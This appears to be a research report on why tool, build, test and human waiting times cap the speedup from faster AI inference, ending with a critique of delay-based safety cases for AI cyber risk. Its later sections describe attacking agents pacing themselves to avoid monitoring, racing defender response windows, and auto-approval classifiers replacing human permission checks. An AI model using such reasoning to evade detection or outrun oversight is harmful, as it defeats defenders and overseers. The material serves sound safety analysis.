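Making generation ten times as fast and halving environment time together make the task 2.9 times as fast. This is more than the 2.2 found by multiplying their separate speedups, because each change increases the share of the remaining time that the other can reduce. How realistic is it to cut environment time by a half or two-thirds?

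### Reusing earlier builds

An incremental build recompiles only the parts of a program that a change affects. *Nix* (2026), a paper about the package manager of that name, cites an estimate that this can make builds up to a hundred times faster. The gain depends on how finely the build tool tracks changes. Nix tracks them by package, so a one-line edit makes it rebuild the entire package. Developers could split a project into many small packages, but each package adds overhead, which cancels the time saved.

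Measured gains from simpler caches are smaller. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system of agents that repair security flaws. For C projects it uses ccache, which stores compiled files and reuses them when the same source code is compiled again. In a trial on 110 projects, ccache worked on 107 and cut build time by 55% on average, with longer builds counting for more. For Java projects, the agents shared one store of downloaded libraries, which cut build time by 66% where it applied.

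Builds rarely take up all of the environment time. If they did, a 66% cut in build time would almost reach break-even at g = 0.4. If they took up half, a 55% cut would reduce environment time by only 28% and make the task 1.2 times as fast.

*CodeReel* (2026) tested reuse with current agents, which wrote code for a video and rendered it at each build. Reusing the frames that an edit hadn't changed cut the median wait per build to 62% of the wait for a full render with Claude Code and 67% with Codex. Whole sessions also ended sooner, and the finished videos had about as many faults as those made with full renders.

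Caching saves little time when something near the start of a build keeps changing. Docker, which many benchmarks use to build containers, reuses the build steps before the first change and reruns the rest. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure, includes 19 tasks that one project's developers completed within five months. Those tasks need six versions of a single library, and each new version forces Docker to repeat the later steps that install dependencies. Some tests also download model weights and datasets while they run, which Docker can't cache.

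A cache can slow a build down. In *When Parallelism Makes Tests Slower*, the software developer James Phoenix describes sending installed packages to a hosted cache and back, although his build machine already had them on its disk. Set-up took five minutes with the cache and 36 seconds without it.

### Restoring a prepared container

Start-up took 31–48% of total time in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, so eliminating it would have made those runs 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Start-up is probably the easiest part of environment time to remove, because the work is the same every time and can happen before the task arrives.

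One method is to start a container, load the software it needs, and save a snapshot of its memory and files to restore later. In *Readie* (2026), restoring a snapshot that already had a large Python package loaded took 0.29–0.42 seconds. The snapshot has to contain the right packages, but an agent may ask for others later in the session. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* lists container caching among the improvements to its cloud agent.

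Some agents also save and restore their environment during a task, for example to undo a failed attempt. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two existing systems, which took 0.84 and 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.64 and 0.42 seconds to restore one. Copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. DeltaBox's fastest method copies a running environment in about 2 milliseconds. At that speed, start-up and recovery would hardly affect g, but builds and tests inside the container would take just as long as before.

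### Running tests in parallel, or running fewer of them

Phoenix, who does most of his development through coding agents, cut one test suite from about 65 seconds to 18 without dropping a test. A script had been running the tests of 26 packages one after another, which left most of the machine's 16 cores idle. The tests needed about 181 seconds of processor time. Dividing that perfectly among the 16 cores would take about 11 seconds, so 18 was already fairly close to the limit.

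His larger suite, with 1,203 tests, ran little faster with more parallel processes. Running the tests took 329 seconds in total across all processes, while preparing the test files took about 500. Each file loaded a large library to get one small function, and running more files at once repeated that work on more cores. Importing only the function nearly halved set-up time for the web tests, from 199 to 104 seconds.

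The web tests also shared a server that could open only ten database connections at a time, so adding test processes mainly lengthened the queue. Some tests missed their deadlines and failed at random, and an agent may spend several steps after such a failure looking for a bug that doesn't exist. At 160 simultaneous requests, only 72% succeeded. Raising the limit to 25 connections increased the success rate to 100% and throughput to 3.7 times its earlier level.

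Running fewer tests can save much more time. Phoenix's agents run only the tests for packages affected by their edits, which takes a few seconds instead of 90. In a project where Claude agents built a C compiler, Anthropic gave the test program a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent gets the same sample every time, so it can tell whether its last edit broke something. The samples differ between agents, so the group still covers all the files.

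If a bug makes 20 tests fail, a 10% sample of the test suite will include at least one of them 88% of the time, but a 1% sample will do so only 18% of the time. Both samples will usually miss a bug that only one test can detect. Phoenix therefore runs the full suite before merging any code, and his quick version switches to the full suite whenever it can't work out which packages an edit affects. The agent gets feedback sooner, but the finished change still has to wait for the full run.

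### Several calls at once

*W&D* (2026) uses parallel tool calls for research agents, which often need many web pages that don't depend on one another. Making the calls in parallel also reduces the number of steps, which shortens generation time.

Coding agents currently save very little time by running tool calls in parallel. *TomasuLLM* examines 212 recorded runs of Claude and Codex agents on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of coding projects that can take hours. The average run spent 9,315 seconds in tools, and parallel calls saved 54 of them, or 0.6%. Fewer than one step in ten contained more than one call.

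Part of the reason is that some models request few tool calls per step. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated consumer products, Grok-4.5 averaged about two calls per step, while some other models averaged at least four. But requesting more calls at once helps only if the calls don't depend on each other. *ParaAgent* (2026) found that a small model that made calls in parallel without regard to their dependencies succeeded no more often than one that made them one at a time.

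The agent can also save time by doing other work while a slow command runs in the background, if there is something useful to do. *AsyncTool* (2026) tested this by giving agents several tasks at once and delaying the tool results. Performance clearly dropped, because the agents had to remember the state of each task, track which steps depended on missing results, and switch tasks at the right moment. Models therefore still need to learn how to work this way.

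### Starting a predicted tool call early

A harness can also guess the next tool call and start it before the model has finished writing it. *SPORK* uses the model's own guess:

1. After the model produces its first token, SPORK sends a second copy of the request, which ends with the opening of a tool call. The model has to name a tool immediately instead of reasoning first.
2. If the model gives the tool's name a probability of at least 90%, SPORK runs the call. Otherwise it asks again when the main copy has reasoned further.
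3. When the main copy writes its own tool call, SPORK compares the two. If the tool and all its arguments match, the agent uses the result of the early call. If anything differs, SPORK discards that result and runs the real call as usual.

The second copy reuses the stored computation for the prompt, so each guess takes about 0.35 seconds. The model, Qwen3-32B, named the right tool at the start of its reasoning in 75% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting the exact arguments was much harder. On GAIA, the set of assistant tasks, 7.6% of guesses were completely right at the start of the reasoning. That rose to 61% after four-fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end, when there was almost no time left to save.

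Tools took 16% of the time on simulated customer-service tasks, 19% on GAIA and 37% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Hiding all the tool time on BrowseComp would make the agent only 1.58 times as fast. The measured gains were smaller: SPORK cut the median GAIA task from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds (10%) and the 95th percentile from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds (18%), with accuracy within one percentage point. On questions that needed only quick Wikipedia searches, the 95th-percentile time fell by about 6%.

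On BrowseComp, tools took 8.9 seconds per step on average, but a correct guess shortened the wait by only 1.0 second. In 83% of steps the tool took less than two seconds, so there was little waiting to remove. A few very slow calls raised the average, and these kept running long after the model had finished writing.

A tool call that starts when the model begins its response can overlap only with that response. If the model spends 5 seconds writing a command for a 10-minute build, starting the build early saves at most 5 seconds, and with an infinitely fast model it would save nothing. Starting calls early therefore can't raise the ceiling on speedup from faster inference, because it only overlaps tool time with generation time that a faster model would remove. With reasoning switched off, the model needed less than a second to write a call, which left little generation time for SPORK to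 overlap with the call, and SPORK slowed the agent to 0.79 times its normal speed.

*AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in recorded runs on Terminal-Bench. Raising generation speed from 50 to 1,000 tokens per second reduced the largest possible overlap from predicting one step ahead from 43.3% to 25.7%. At the higher speed, predicting five steps ahead raised the largest possible overlap to 65.2%, because slow commands could overlap with one another. But the chance of predicting every command correctly fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five.

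The system guesses which slow command the agent will eventually need, without predicting the whole chain of commands before it, and runs that command in a copy of the environment. If the agent later issues that exact command and the files haven't changed, the result is valid whatever else the agent did in between. While a command is running, a small model also guesses its output, and the main model continues from the guess. The system keeps this continuation only if the real output is identical to the guess.

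Shortening the slow commands can save the most time, because the 17% of calls that lasted a second or more accounted for 97% of tool time. The system cut total time by an average of 11.8% at 50 tokens per second (a 1.13x speedup) and 32.5% at 1,000 (1.48x). Chen and colleagues replayed the same recorded runs each time, so the tests don't show whether a live agent would have behaved differently.

TomasuLLM also predicts several steps ahead, and it did run live agents. It made them 1.31 times as fast on SWE-bench Verified, 1.35 times on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.27 times on SWE-Marathon. The agents solved 41.7% of SWE-bench tasks both with and without it. The speedup closely tracked the share of time spent on tools. On SWE-Marathon, it averaged 1.07 times for tasks where tools took less than 15% of the time and 1.60 times where they took more than 40%.

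At g = 0.4, a speedup of 1.31 is equivalent to removing about 39% of environment time. Matching the speedup from an infinitely fast model would require removing two-thirds of environment time.

### What a wrong prediction costs

If the predicted call only reads a file or a web page, a wrong guess wastes some computing. TomasuLLM's system used 42% of its predictions, and its developers estimate that it would stop saving time if that share fell to about 20%. Wrong guesses also take processor time from other work, so *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) advises against making many speculative calls to a tool that needs a lot of computing.

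Running a command on a wrong prediction can do damage if the command changes something. For example, the harness might predict that the agent will delete an old test database when the agent decides to keep it. Inside a sandbox, the harness can run the deletion on a copy and then discard the copy. *BunshinRL* (2026) copies the agent's whole workspace for this purpose. But a sandbox cannot undo an email, a payment or a request that changes a remote server.

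*SPECMEM* (2026) simulated the danger of running predicted tool calls early, using streams of 400 calls, 45% of them irreversible. Its crude predictor assumed that each call would repeat the user's last call to the same tool. Running every prediction immediately caused 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running only confident predictions reduced the number but not to zero. Blocking early runs of any tool marked as irreversible prevented all such actions. About 214 harmless calls could still start early, but about 41 correct predictions had to wait.

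Existing systems follow much the same rule. SPORK starts only tools that its operator has listed as read-only. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) holds unsafe calls until the agent has confirmed them. TomasuLLM lets predicted commands change files in a private copy but blocks network messages that it can't postpone. It never runs a predicted restart of a shared server, or a predicted edit, because the right edit depends on what the agent has just read.

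These rules matter a great deal for agents that attack or test live networks. A login attempt can lock an account and a scan can trigger an alarm, so a harness can't safely run them speculatively. The target is someone else's machine, and the harness has no copy of it to use instead.

### More thinking, fewer test runs

Tool time also depends on which commands the model issues and how often. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 (85%) and 108 of 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash (97%). They ignored anything the agent did between shell commands when counting repeats. The repeats took 7.4% of Haiku's time and 20.5% of GLM's, and the longest series was 56 runs.

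Some of these repeats were probably useful, since a programmer also reruns a test after each edit. Even with all of them eliminated, Haiku would have been 1.08 times as fast and GLM 1.26 times as fast. The difference between the models suggests that a better model can spend less time waiting for the same tests.

Reasoning before acting might have a similar effect. When Yuan and colleagues gave Gemma4-31B a set of data-analytics tasks, it averaged 108.8 turns (steps in which the agent calls a tool) per task with reasoning off and 18.0 with reasoning on. Most of the gap came from failed file edits. Without reasoning, the model tried to edit files 2,757 times, failed in 95.4% of those attempts, and often repeated the failed edits without recovering. The longest run had 786 turns. Qwen3.6-27B showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

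This is weaker evidence about waiting time than the turn counts suggest, because a failed edit takes very little tool time. On GAIA, reasoning came with slower web fetches and longer sub-agent runs. But where tests are slow, an agent that finds a mistake by thinking doesn't have to wait for a test to reveal it.

Faster inference makes that exchange cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test suite takes 5 minutes and an agent needs four attempts to fix a bug, with one minute of generation before each test run:

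| Behavior | Attempts | Generation per attempt (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 10× faster, same behavior | 4 | 0.1 | 20.4 |
| 10× faster, four times as much thinking | 2 | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| 10× faster, more attempts | 8 | 0.1 | 40.8 |

Generation takes 4 of the original 24 minutes, so faster generation alone can make the task at most 1.2 times as fast. If the faster model generates four times as much reasoning and this halves the number of attempts, half of the tests are avoided and the task finishes 2.2 times as fast.

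The last row shows the opposite risk. A model that can write a new attempt in six seconds might make so many more attempts that the task takes longer than it did with the slow model. This risk is worth taking seriously because Anthropic reported from its compiler project that Claude has no sense of elapsed time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Developers can counter this by limiting test runs or telling the model how long each one takes.

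### Work that still takes hours

The best argument for a lasting speed limit comes from jobs whose results can't be known without running them. A training run, a physical simulation or a search for crashing inputs may need hours of processor time, and caching helps little if each run is new. Chen and colleagues give training metrics as an example of output that a model can't reliably guess. More hardware can shorten some of these jobs, but Amdahl's law also applies inside the tool, so any part that must run in sequence sets a minimum run time.

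Long commands are common in long projects. The average SWE-Marathon run contained 31 tool calls of at least 30 seconds, and runs that trained models or restructured code contained between 22 and 75. On Parameter golf, the task with the highest share of tool time (74%), TomasuLLM still made the agent 2.07 times as fast by starting work earlier and overlapping it. This doesn't shorten individual commands, so if the agent needs the result of one six-hour experiment to design the next, the two experiments still take at least twelve hours.

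An agent can save time by running a smaller experiment, just as the compiler project runs a sample of its tests. Training on a tenth of the data might be enough to reject a bad idea. But a promising result may not hold at full scale, so someone who needs to be confident in it still has to run the full experiment. Codex-Spark goes further and runs no tests by default, so the task ends sooner but any errors are found later.

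Large projects add another limit because many agents share the same machines. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser over about a week, and they wrote more than a million lines of code. VirtusLab, a consultancy, reports in *Disk I/O optimized for concurrent agent workloads (Cursor lesson)* that Cursor found disk access becomes a bottleneck when hundreds of agents share infrastructure. This account is second-hand, but it fits the disk delays that Choi and colleagues measured under heavy load. VirtusLab recommends dividing the code into self-contained modules, so that an edit triggers a small build, and spreading disk reads and writes across those modules.

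Phoenix found a similar problem on a much smaller project. Interrupted test runs had left 2,217 temporary data structures in a shared database, and the same tests on the same code took 119 seconds instead of 70. Four sets of tests from different branches had also competed for the database at the same time. He fixed this by deleting leftovers after two hours instead of 24 and giving each run a separate database.

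## Waiting for people and outside systems

A company can speed up its own builds and tests, but its agents also wait for people to reply and for outside systems. In the logs of daily coding that Zhu and colleagues collected, human thinking took 92.3% of the time between a session's first and last events, tools took 4.8%, and generation took 3.3%. With an infinitely fast model, the sessions as a whole would finish only 1/(1−0.033) = 1.03 times as fast.

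### The user's next message

Human thinking, the gap before a user's next message, can include lunch, meetings and sleep. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because some people left a session open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at one hour, people accounted for 64.3% of the time, tools for 21.2% and generation for 14.5%. That raises the maximum speedup from faster generation to 1.17 times.

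Both ceilings describe supervised use. Excluding the time spent waiting for people, generation takes about 41% of the remaining time, and the ceiling on speedup returns to 1.7. The median session contained only one request, so it had no such wait. Even for supervised work, the ceiling of 1.03 holds only if people take as long to reply as before. Someone who leaves the desk during a ten-minute run might stay for a ten-second one and reply sooner.

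*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a much larger dataset of 13.5 million sessions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent from one week in June 2026. In sessions with several user messages, the median shares of time were 80.1% for the user's idle time, 13.7% for the model and 2.0% for tools. In sessions with a single message and at least one tool call, the model's median share was 87.7%, which limits the speedup from faster inference to 8.1 times. This limit is far above 1.7, partly because it is calculated from a median rather than from total time.

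Liu and colleagues give two medians for the length of a user's pause, 25 minutes and 3–4 minutes, and don't explain the difference. The shorter one fits better with their median session length of 4.2 minutes.

A pause while a person is away can also add to the generation time of the model's next reply, because the provider eventually deletes the cached computation for the conversation. After pauses of less than two minutes, the cache typically still supplied at least 95% of the prompt. After more than ten minutes, it typically supplied 5% or less, so the model had to process nearly the whole conversation again.

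Agents still wait when no person has to answer. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) timed Claude Code agents as they added 11 features to an iPhone app in one night. Another Claude session managed them, and two AI models reviewed each feature. The model worked for 26% of the 14.6 hours, and waiting for the AI reviewers took another 5%. Most of the rest was spent on tests and video recordings in a phone simulator.

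Infinitely fast inference would have made that night's work at most 1.35 times faster, or about 1.45 times if the reviewers spent all their time generating and also became infinitely fast. These figures come from one developer's project, and Blahunka expects that about 10% of the time was assigned to the wrong category. But they show that an unattended agent can still spend most of its time waiting.

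### Permission prompts

Permission prompts are a deliberate policy that the operator can usually change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents and finds that only run-time approval makes the agent stop for a decision. In a made-up example, 40 commands that each wait 15 seconds for approval add ten minutes. Some products replace these prompts with a single approval of the whole plan, which could take less time, but only if the user is there to read it. Plan approvals in the TraceLab logs took 21 minutes on average.

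People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual permission requests. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

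In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each tool call, which replaces the wait for a person with a short wait for a model. Some waits for people remain, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also tested how much protection human approval had provided. It showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment, not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Still, the result suggests that an operator can remove most waits for approval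 without losing much protection.

### How long agents run between interventions

Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports 94 minutes at the same percentile among Jellyfish's customers. In 83% of the longest runs, people were active for no more than 30% of the time.

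How often people intervene depends on what counts as an intervention. In Anthropic's study, experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns and new users 5%. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, but most of these were corrections after the agent had finished. Such corrections add another round of work but don't hold up a running agent. Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns.

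Some of the stops that the agent initiates are easy to avoid. Anthropic found that 12% of all agent-initiated stops were requests for missing passwords, tokens or access, which an operator could often supply in advance. In another 35%, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches. Removing those stops means letting the model choose, and a wrong choice could waste more time than asking the user would take.

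### Code review

Finished code often waits for a reviewer, usually as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can inspect before it enters the shared code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source pull requests that people and AI had produced together. The average time to close them ranged from 0.18 to 2.26 days, depending on the contributor and on whether the project accepted the change.

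Even the shortest of these averages is more than four hours. Suppose an agent works for one hour, with generation taking 41% of it, and then waits 4.3 hours for a reviewer. Generation is less than 8% of the total time, so faster inference could speed up the whole task by a factor of at most 1.08.

Often no person reviews the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests received a recorded review, but for 58% of those, the only reviewers were other agents. So about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review, although maintainers may have read others without commenting.

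This complicates speed comparisons. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to acceptance than people's in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found them faster, but by a negligible margin. Easier changes or lighter review could explain the difference. When people do review AI-generated code, it seems to take them more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

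An agent can start another task while its last change waits for review, but the reviewer still limits how many changes a team can finish. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, one person can review three changes an hour, however many agents produce them. *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to this problem, with human judgment as the part that runs in sequence. Osmani estimates from experience that most people can properly review the work of only a few agents at a time.

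AI reviewers can keep the wait for review short. Blahunka's AI reviewers took about four minutes per feature. But they found 127 problems, about 36 of them real bugs, and the rounds of fixes took 289 minutes because the agents had to repeat the slow simulator checks.

### Delays in outside systems

Outside systems cause delays for different reasons, which determine who can shorten them:

| Wait | Main cause | Who can shorten it |
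|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | Physical distance, plus software overhead | The operator, by running the agent closer to the service |
| Rate limit | Policy, often to protect limited capacity | The service's owner |
| Queue for shared test machines | Capacity | Whoever pays for the machines |
| Overloaded model service | Capacity | The provider, or an operator who can switch to another |
| Account lockout | Policy | The system's administrator |
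| Scheduled job | Policy | Whoever sets the schedule |

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip between computers 6,000 kilometers apart takes at least 60 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters when a model takes five seconds to reply, but at 10,000 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes only 30 milliseconds to generate, half as long as the round trip.

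A rate limit restricts how much a customer can use a service in a given period. A website that accepts 60 requests a minute needs at least 50 minutes to handle 3,000 of them, however fast the model writes them. Limits on the model itself may matter only after inference speeds up. Suppose a provider allows 30,000 output tokens a minute. An agent generating 65 tokens per second would stay under that limit, but one generating 1,000 per second would reach it in 30 seconds.

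Switching models can avoid the wait, but it adds prompt processing. Liu and colleagues found that users or the software changed models in about 6.4% of sessions, mostly after errors or rate limits. On the first request after a switch, the cache supplied only 8% of the prompt on average, so the new model had to process almost all of it again.

Overloaded services can stop an agent completely, as happened to Claude in Erdem's break-in tests. The operator can shorten the harness's pauses between retries, but that doesn't give the provider more capacity.

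Queues for test machines can grow quickly. Jellyfish Research describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for a service that builds and tests code. In the standard model of a single machine with randomly arriving jobs of varying length, the average wait is the average job length multiplied by u/(1−u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. With ten-minute jobs, the wait is 10 minutes when the machine is busy half the time and 90 minutes when it is busy 90% of the time. Faster agents could cause that increase by submitting 1.8 times as many jobs. A second machine would cut the 90-minute wait to about 2.5 minutes.

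Account lockouts are meant to slow password guessing. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 15 minutes, nobody can try more than about 20 passwords an hour on that account, and a faster model doesn't raise that limit.

Scheduled jobs can make the formula for the ceiling wrong, because the length of the wait depends on when the agent finishes. Suppose a test job runs every night at 2:00. An agent starts at 22:00 and needs 250 minutes, half of them for generation, so it finishes at 2:10 and waits until the next night. The job starts 28 hours after the agent did. Generation is only 7% of that time, which implies a ceiling of 1.08. But with a model 10% faster, the agent would finish before 2:00, and the job would start after four hours instead of 28. In other cases, even a much faster model would save no time, because the agent would still have to wait for the same 2:00 start.

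### Waits during cyber attacks

Some steps in a network attack have to wait for a person at the target to act. Happe and Cito's tests used simulated users, which kept this wait short. Other steps depend on a system event, such as a restart. A faster model can't make the person act or the event happen sooner. But these waits delay the attack only if they are on the critical path, and an attacker may find another route that avoids them.

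Working quickly can also make an attacker easier to detect, because many monitoring systems look for unusually fast or frequent activity. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to work more slowly than the model allows, though one who doesn't mind being discovered can skip this delay. A test that scores only successful break-ins gives an agent no reason to avoid detection, so its run times may underestimate how long a covert attack would take. How much any of these delays helps the defender depends on how quickly the defender would respond.

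An agent carrying out an attack may also have to wait for the people directing it. Anthropic's February study estimated that 67% of tool calls in highly complex work, a category that includes finding unknown security flaws, had some human involvement, compared with 87% in the simplest work. These estimates rely on Claude's classifications of activity by Anthropic's customers, and they don't measure how long the agents waited.

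### Sorting waits by who can remove them

To estimate how fast a task could become, an analyst can sort its waits into those that the operator can remove, those that only someone else can remove, and those that nobody can. Here is an invented eight-hour task with no overlapping operations:

| Part of the task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Generation | 96 |
| Removable by the operator: permission prompts and queues for its own test machines | 144 |
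| Removable only by someone else: another company's review and rate limit | 228 |
| Fixed: an outdoor sensor that needs time to take a reading | 12 |
| **Total** | **480** |

An infinitely fast model would make this task 1.25 times as fast. If the operator also removed its own waits, the task would run twice as fast as it does now. Any further speedup would require the other company's cooperation, which could cut the task to 12 minutes, 40 times as fast as now.

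The same wait can belong in different rows for different operators. A small software firm can't add capacity to its model provider's servers or hurry a client's reviewers. An AI company using its own model internally may control the servers, the test machines and the reviewers' working hours, so it could remove much more of the waiting. A wait can also change rows during a task. An account lockout is someone else's policy when an attack begins, but an intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

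## Judging a safety argument that relies on these delays

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common type is the inability argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), this is the claim that an AI system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Waits for tools, people and outside systems suggest a version based on delay, with four premises:

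1. The harmful task needs at least n interactions with the environment, each of which depends on the result of the one before.
2. Each interaction takes at least some minimum time, t.
3. The total, n × t, is longer than the time available, D.
4. Faster inference does not change n, t or D.

If all four premises are true, the system cannot finish in time, no matter how fast its model runs. Any weakness in the argument must therefore be in the premises.

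### Published inability arguments

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early template for arguing that an AI system poses an acceptable risk of cyber attacks. It starts with a risk model, such as the system helping someone with little security training to attack critical infrastructure. Testers then choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack, and measure how well the system does on them. The example uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared program to find a hidden string. If the system doesn't raise the person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, the developer can claim that this risk is acceptable.

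That argument depends on the system failing the tasks no matter how much time it has. Goemans and colleagues assume that low-skilled attackers can spend several weeks on an operation and the best-funded states can spend years, so a few hours of builds and scans would not stop either group. They also warn that new kinds of attack could do harm faster than a developer can notice and respond.

By 2026, companies were making inability arguments about much harder tasks. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the company's Critical level of cyber capability. A Critical model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The definition sets no time limit. OpenAI had Sol search widely used software for flaws in campaigns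 lasting several days, but Sol never produced a complete working attack. The main obstacle was judgment, such as deciding which leads to pursue further.

OpenAI could not make the same argument for its next model, Astra. It announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the definition of that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and its case for doing so relied on safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

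A delay argument might fit AI research better, because training runs can take hours or days, but it could still overlook how much agents speed up people's work. An agent that can't finish a task in time may still help people finish it sooner. An earlier safety argument drew a similar objection. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. One of its objections was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

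None of these published cases uses the argument from delays, which is closer to the informal reasoning Gwern argues against in the essay on AI speedups.

### A minimum time, not a ratio

Showing that a task takes longer than the time available requires comparing the task's duration with that time. A generation share or a speedup ceiling isn't enough, because neither gives a duration. In Erdem's break-in tests, the model with the lowest ceiling, 1.05, had an average run of about seven minutes. Faster inference would hardly help that agent, but few defenders could respond within seven minutes. Conversely, a task that takes 1,000 hours now and has a ceiling of 50 would still take 20 hours with an infinitely fast model.

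Suppose that a harmful task takes an agent 20 hours, with 12 hours of generation and 8 of environment time, and that nothing overlaps. If generation becomes k times faster, the task takes 12/k + 8 hours. The table shows whether the agent finishes before a defender who needs 12 hours to respond, or one who needs 6:

| Change | Total (hours) | Beats a 12-hour response? | Beats a 6-hour response? |
|---|---|---|---|
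| None | 20 | No | No |
| 10× faster generation | 9.2 | Yes | No |
| Infinitely fast generation | 8 | Yes | No |
| Half the environment time | 16 | No | No |
| 10× faster generation and half the environment time | 5.2 | Yes | Yes |

Making inference more than three times faster is enough for the agent to finish within the 12-hour window. Faster inference alone can't get it within the 6-hour window, because the environment takes 8 hours. But if inference is ten times faster, the attacker only has to cut environment time to below 4.8 hours. That is a reduction of just over 40%, and developers have made larger cuts to some builds and test suites. A tester who timed the agent only at its original speed would have found it too slow for either window.

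The 8 hours also have to be a true minimum. The fastest successful run shows only that an agent can do the task in that time, and a faster run may still be possible however many slow ones there have been. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why each wait can't shrink, for example because a chemical reaction takes an hour or because another company enforces a rate limit.

### How long the defender takes

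The time available to an attack can be as hard to establish as the time it needs. *SoK* (2026), which covers AI and the security of critical infrastructure, recommends measuring from the start of an incident to effective containment. A quick alert is of little use if nobody can act on it for hours. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time. Attacks range from ransomware that may finish encrypting files in under 5 minutes to intrusions that spread through a network over days.

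The attacker can also choose when to start. If a company usually responds within 6 hours but takes 12 at weekends, the safety argument has to hold for a 12-hour response. In the example, it does not hold if inference is ten times faster.

The time of detection also matters. A safety argument can compare the response time with the length of the whole task only if the defender detects the attack at the beginning. Suppose the 20-hour attack stays hidden until its last quarter, which contains 3 hours of generation and 2 hours of environment time. The attacker then needs only 5 more hours and finishes before either response does, even without faster inference. The 6-hour response ends 21 hours after the attack began.

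### More work in the same time

An attacker with a fixed amount of time may prefer doing more in that time to finishing early. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) makes this point about parallel computing. At Sandia National Laboratories, three programs achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors, although 0.4–0.8% of their work was sequential. Amdahl's law would limit such programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200 if the problem stayed the same size, but people with a larger machine usually run a larger problem. They keep the run time about constant and use the extra processors for finer detail, while program loading and other sequential parts hardly grow.

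An agent can use faster inference in the same way. Suppose the attacker in the example still has 20 hours and generation becomes ten times faster. If the agent still spends 12 of those hours generating, it produces ten times as many tokens. The original system would have needed 120 hours of generation plus 8 hours for everything else, or 128 hours in total. The faster agent therefore does 6.4 times as much work in the same 20 hours, even though the speedup ceiling for the original task is 2.5.

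*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical, and the example is consistent with this. Generation takes 120 of the larger job's 128 hours, or 93.75%, and Amdahl's formula with that share and k = 10 also gives a speedup of 6.4.

The calculation assumes that the extra tokens need no extra tool time. That is plausible for planning, or for studying code the agent has already read, but not for trying more attacks on a live server. If tool time grew in proportion to the tokens, the agent could do only 2.2 times as much of everything (20/9.2). Inference that is ten times faster would therefore give the attacker between 2.2 and 10 times as many tokens.

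In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so many attackers could afford them.

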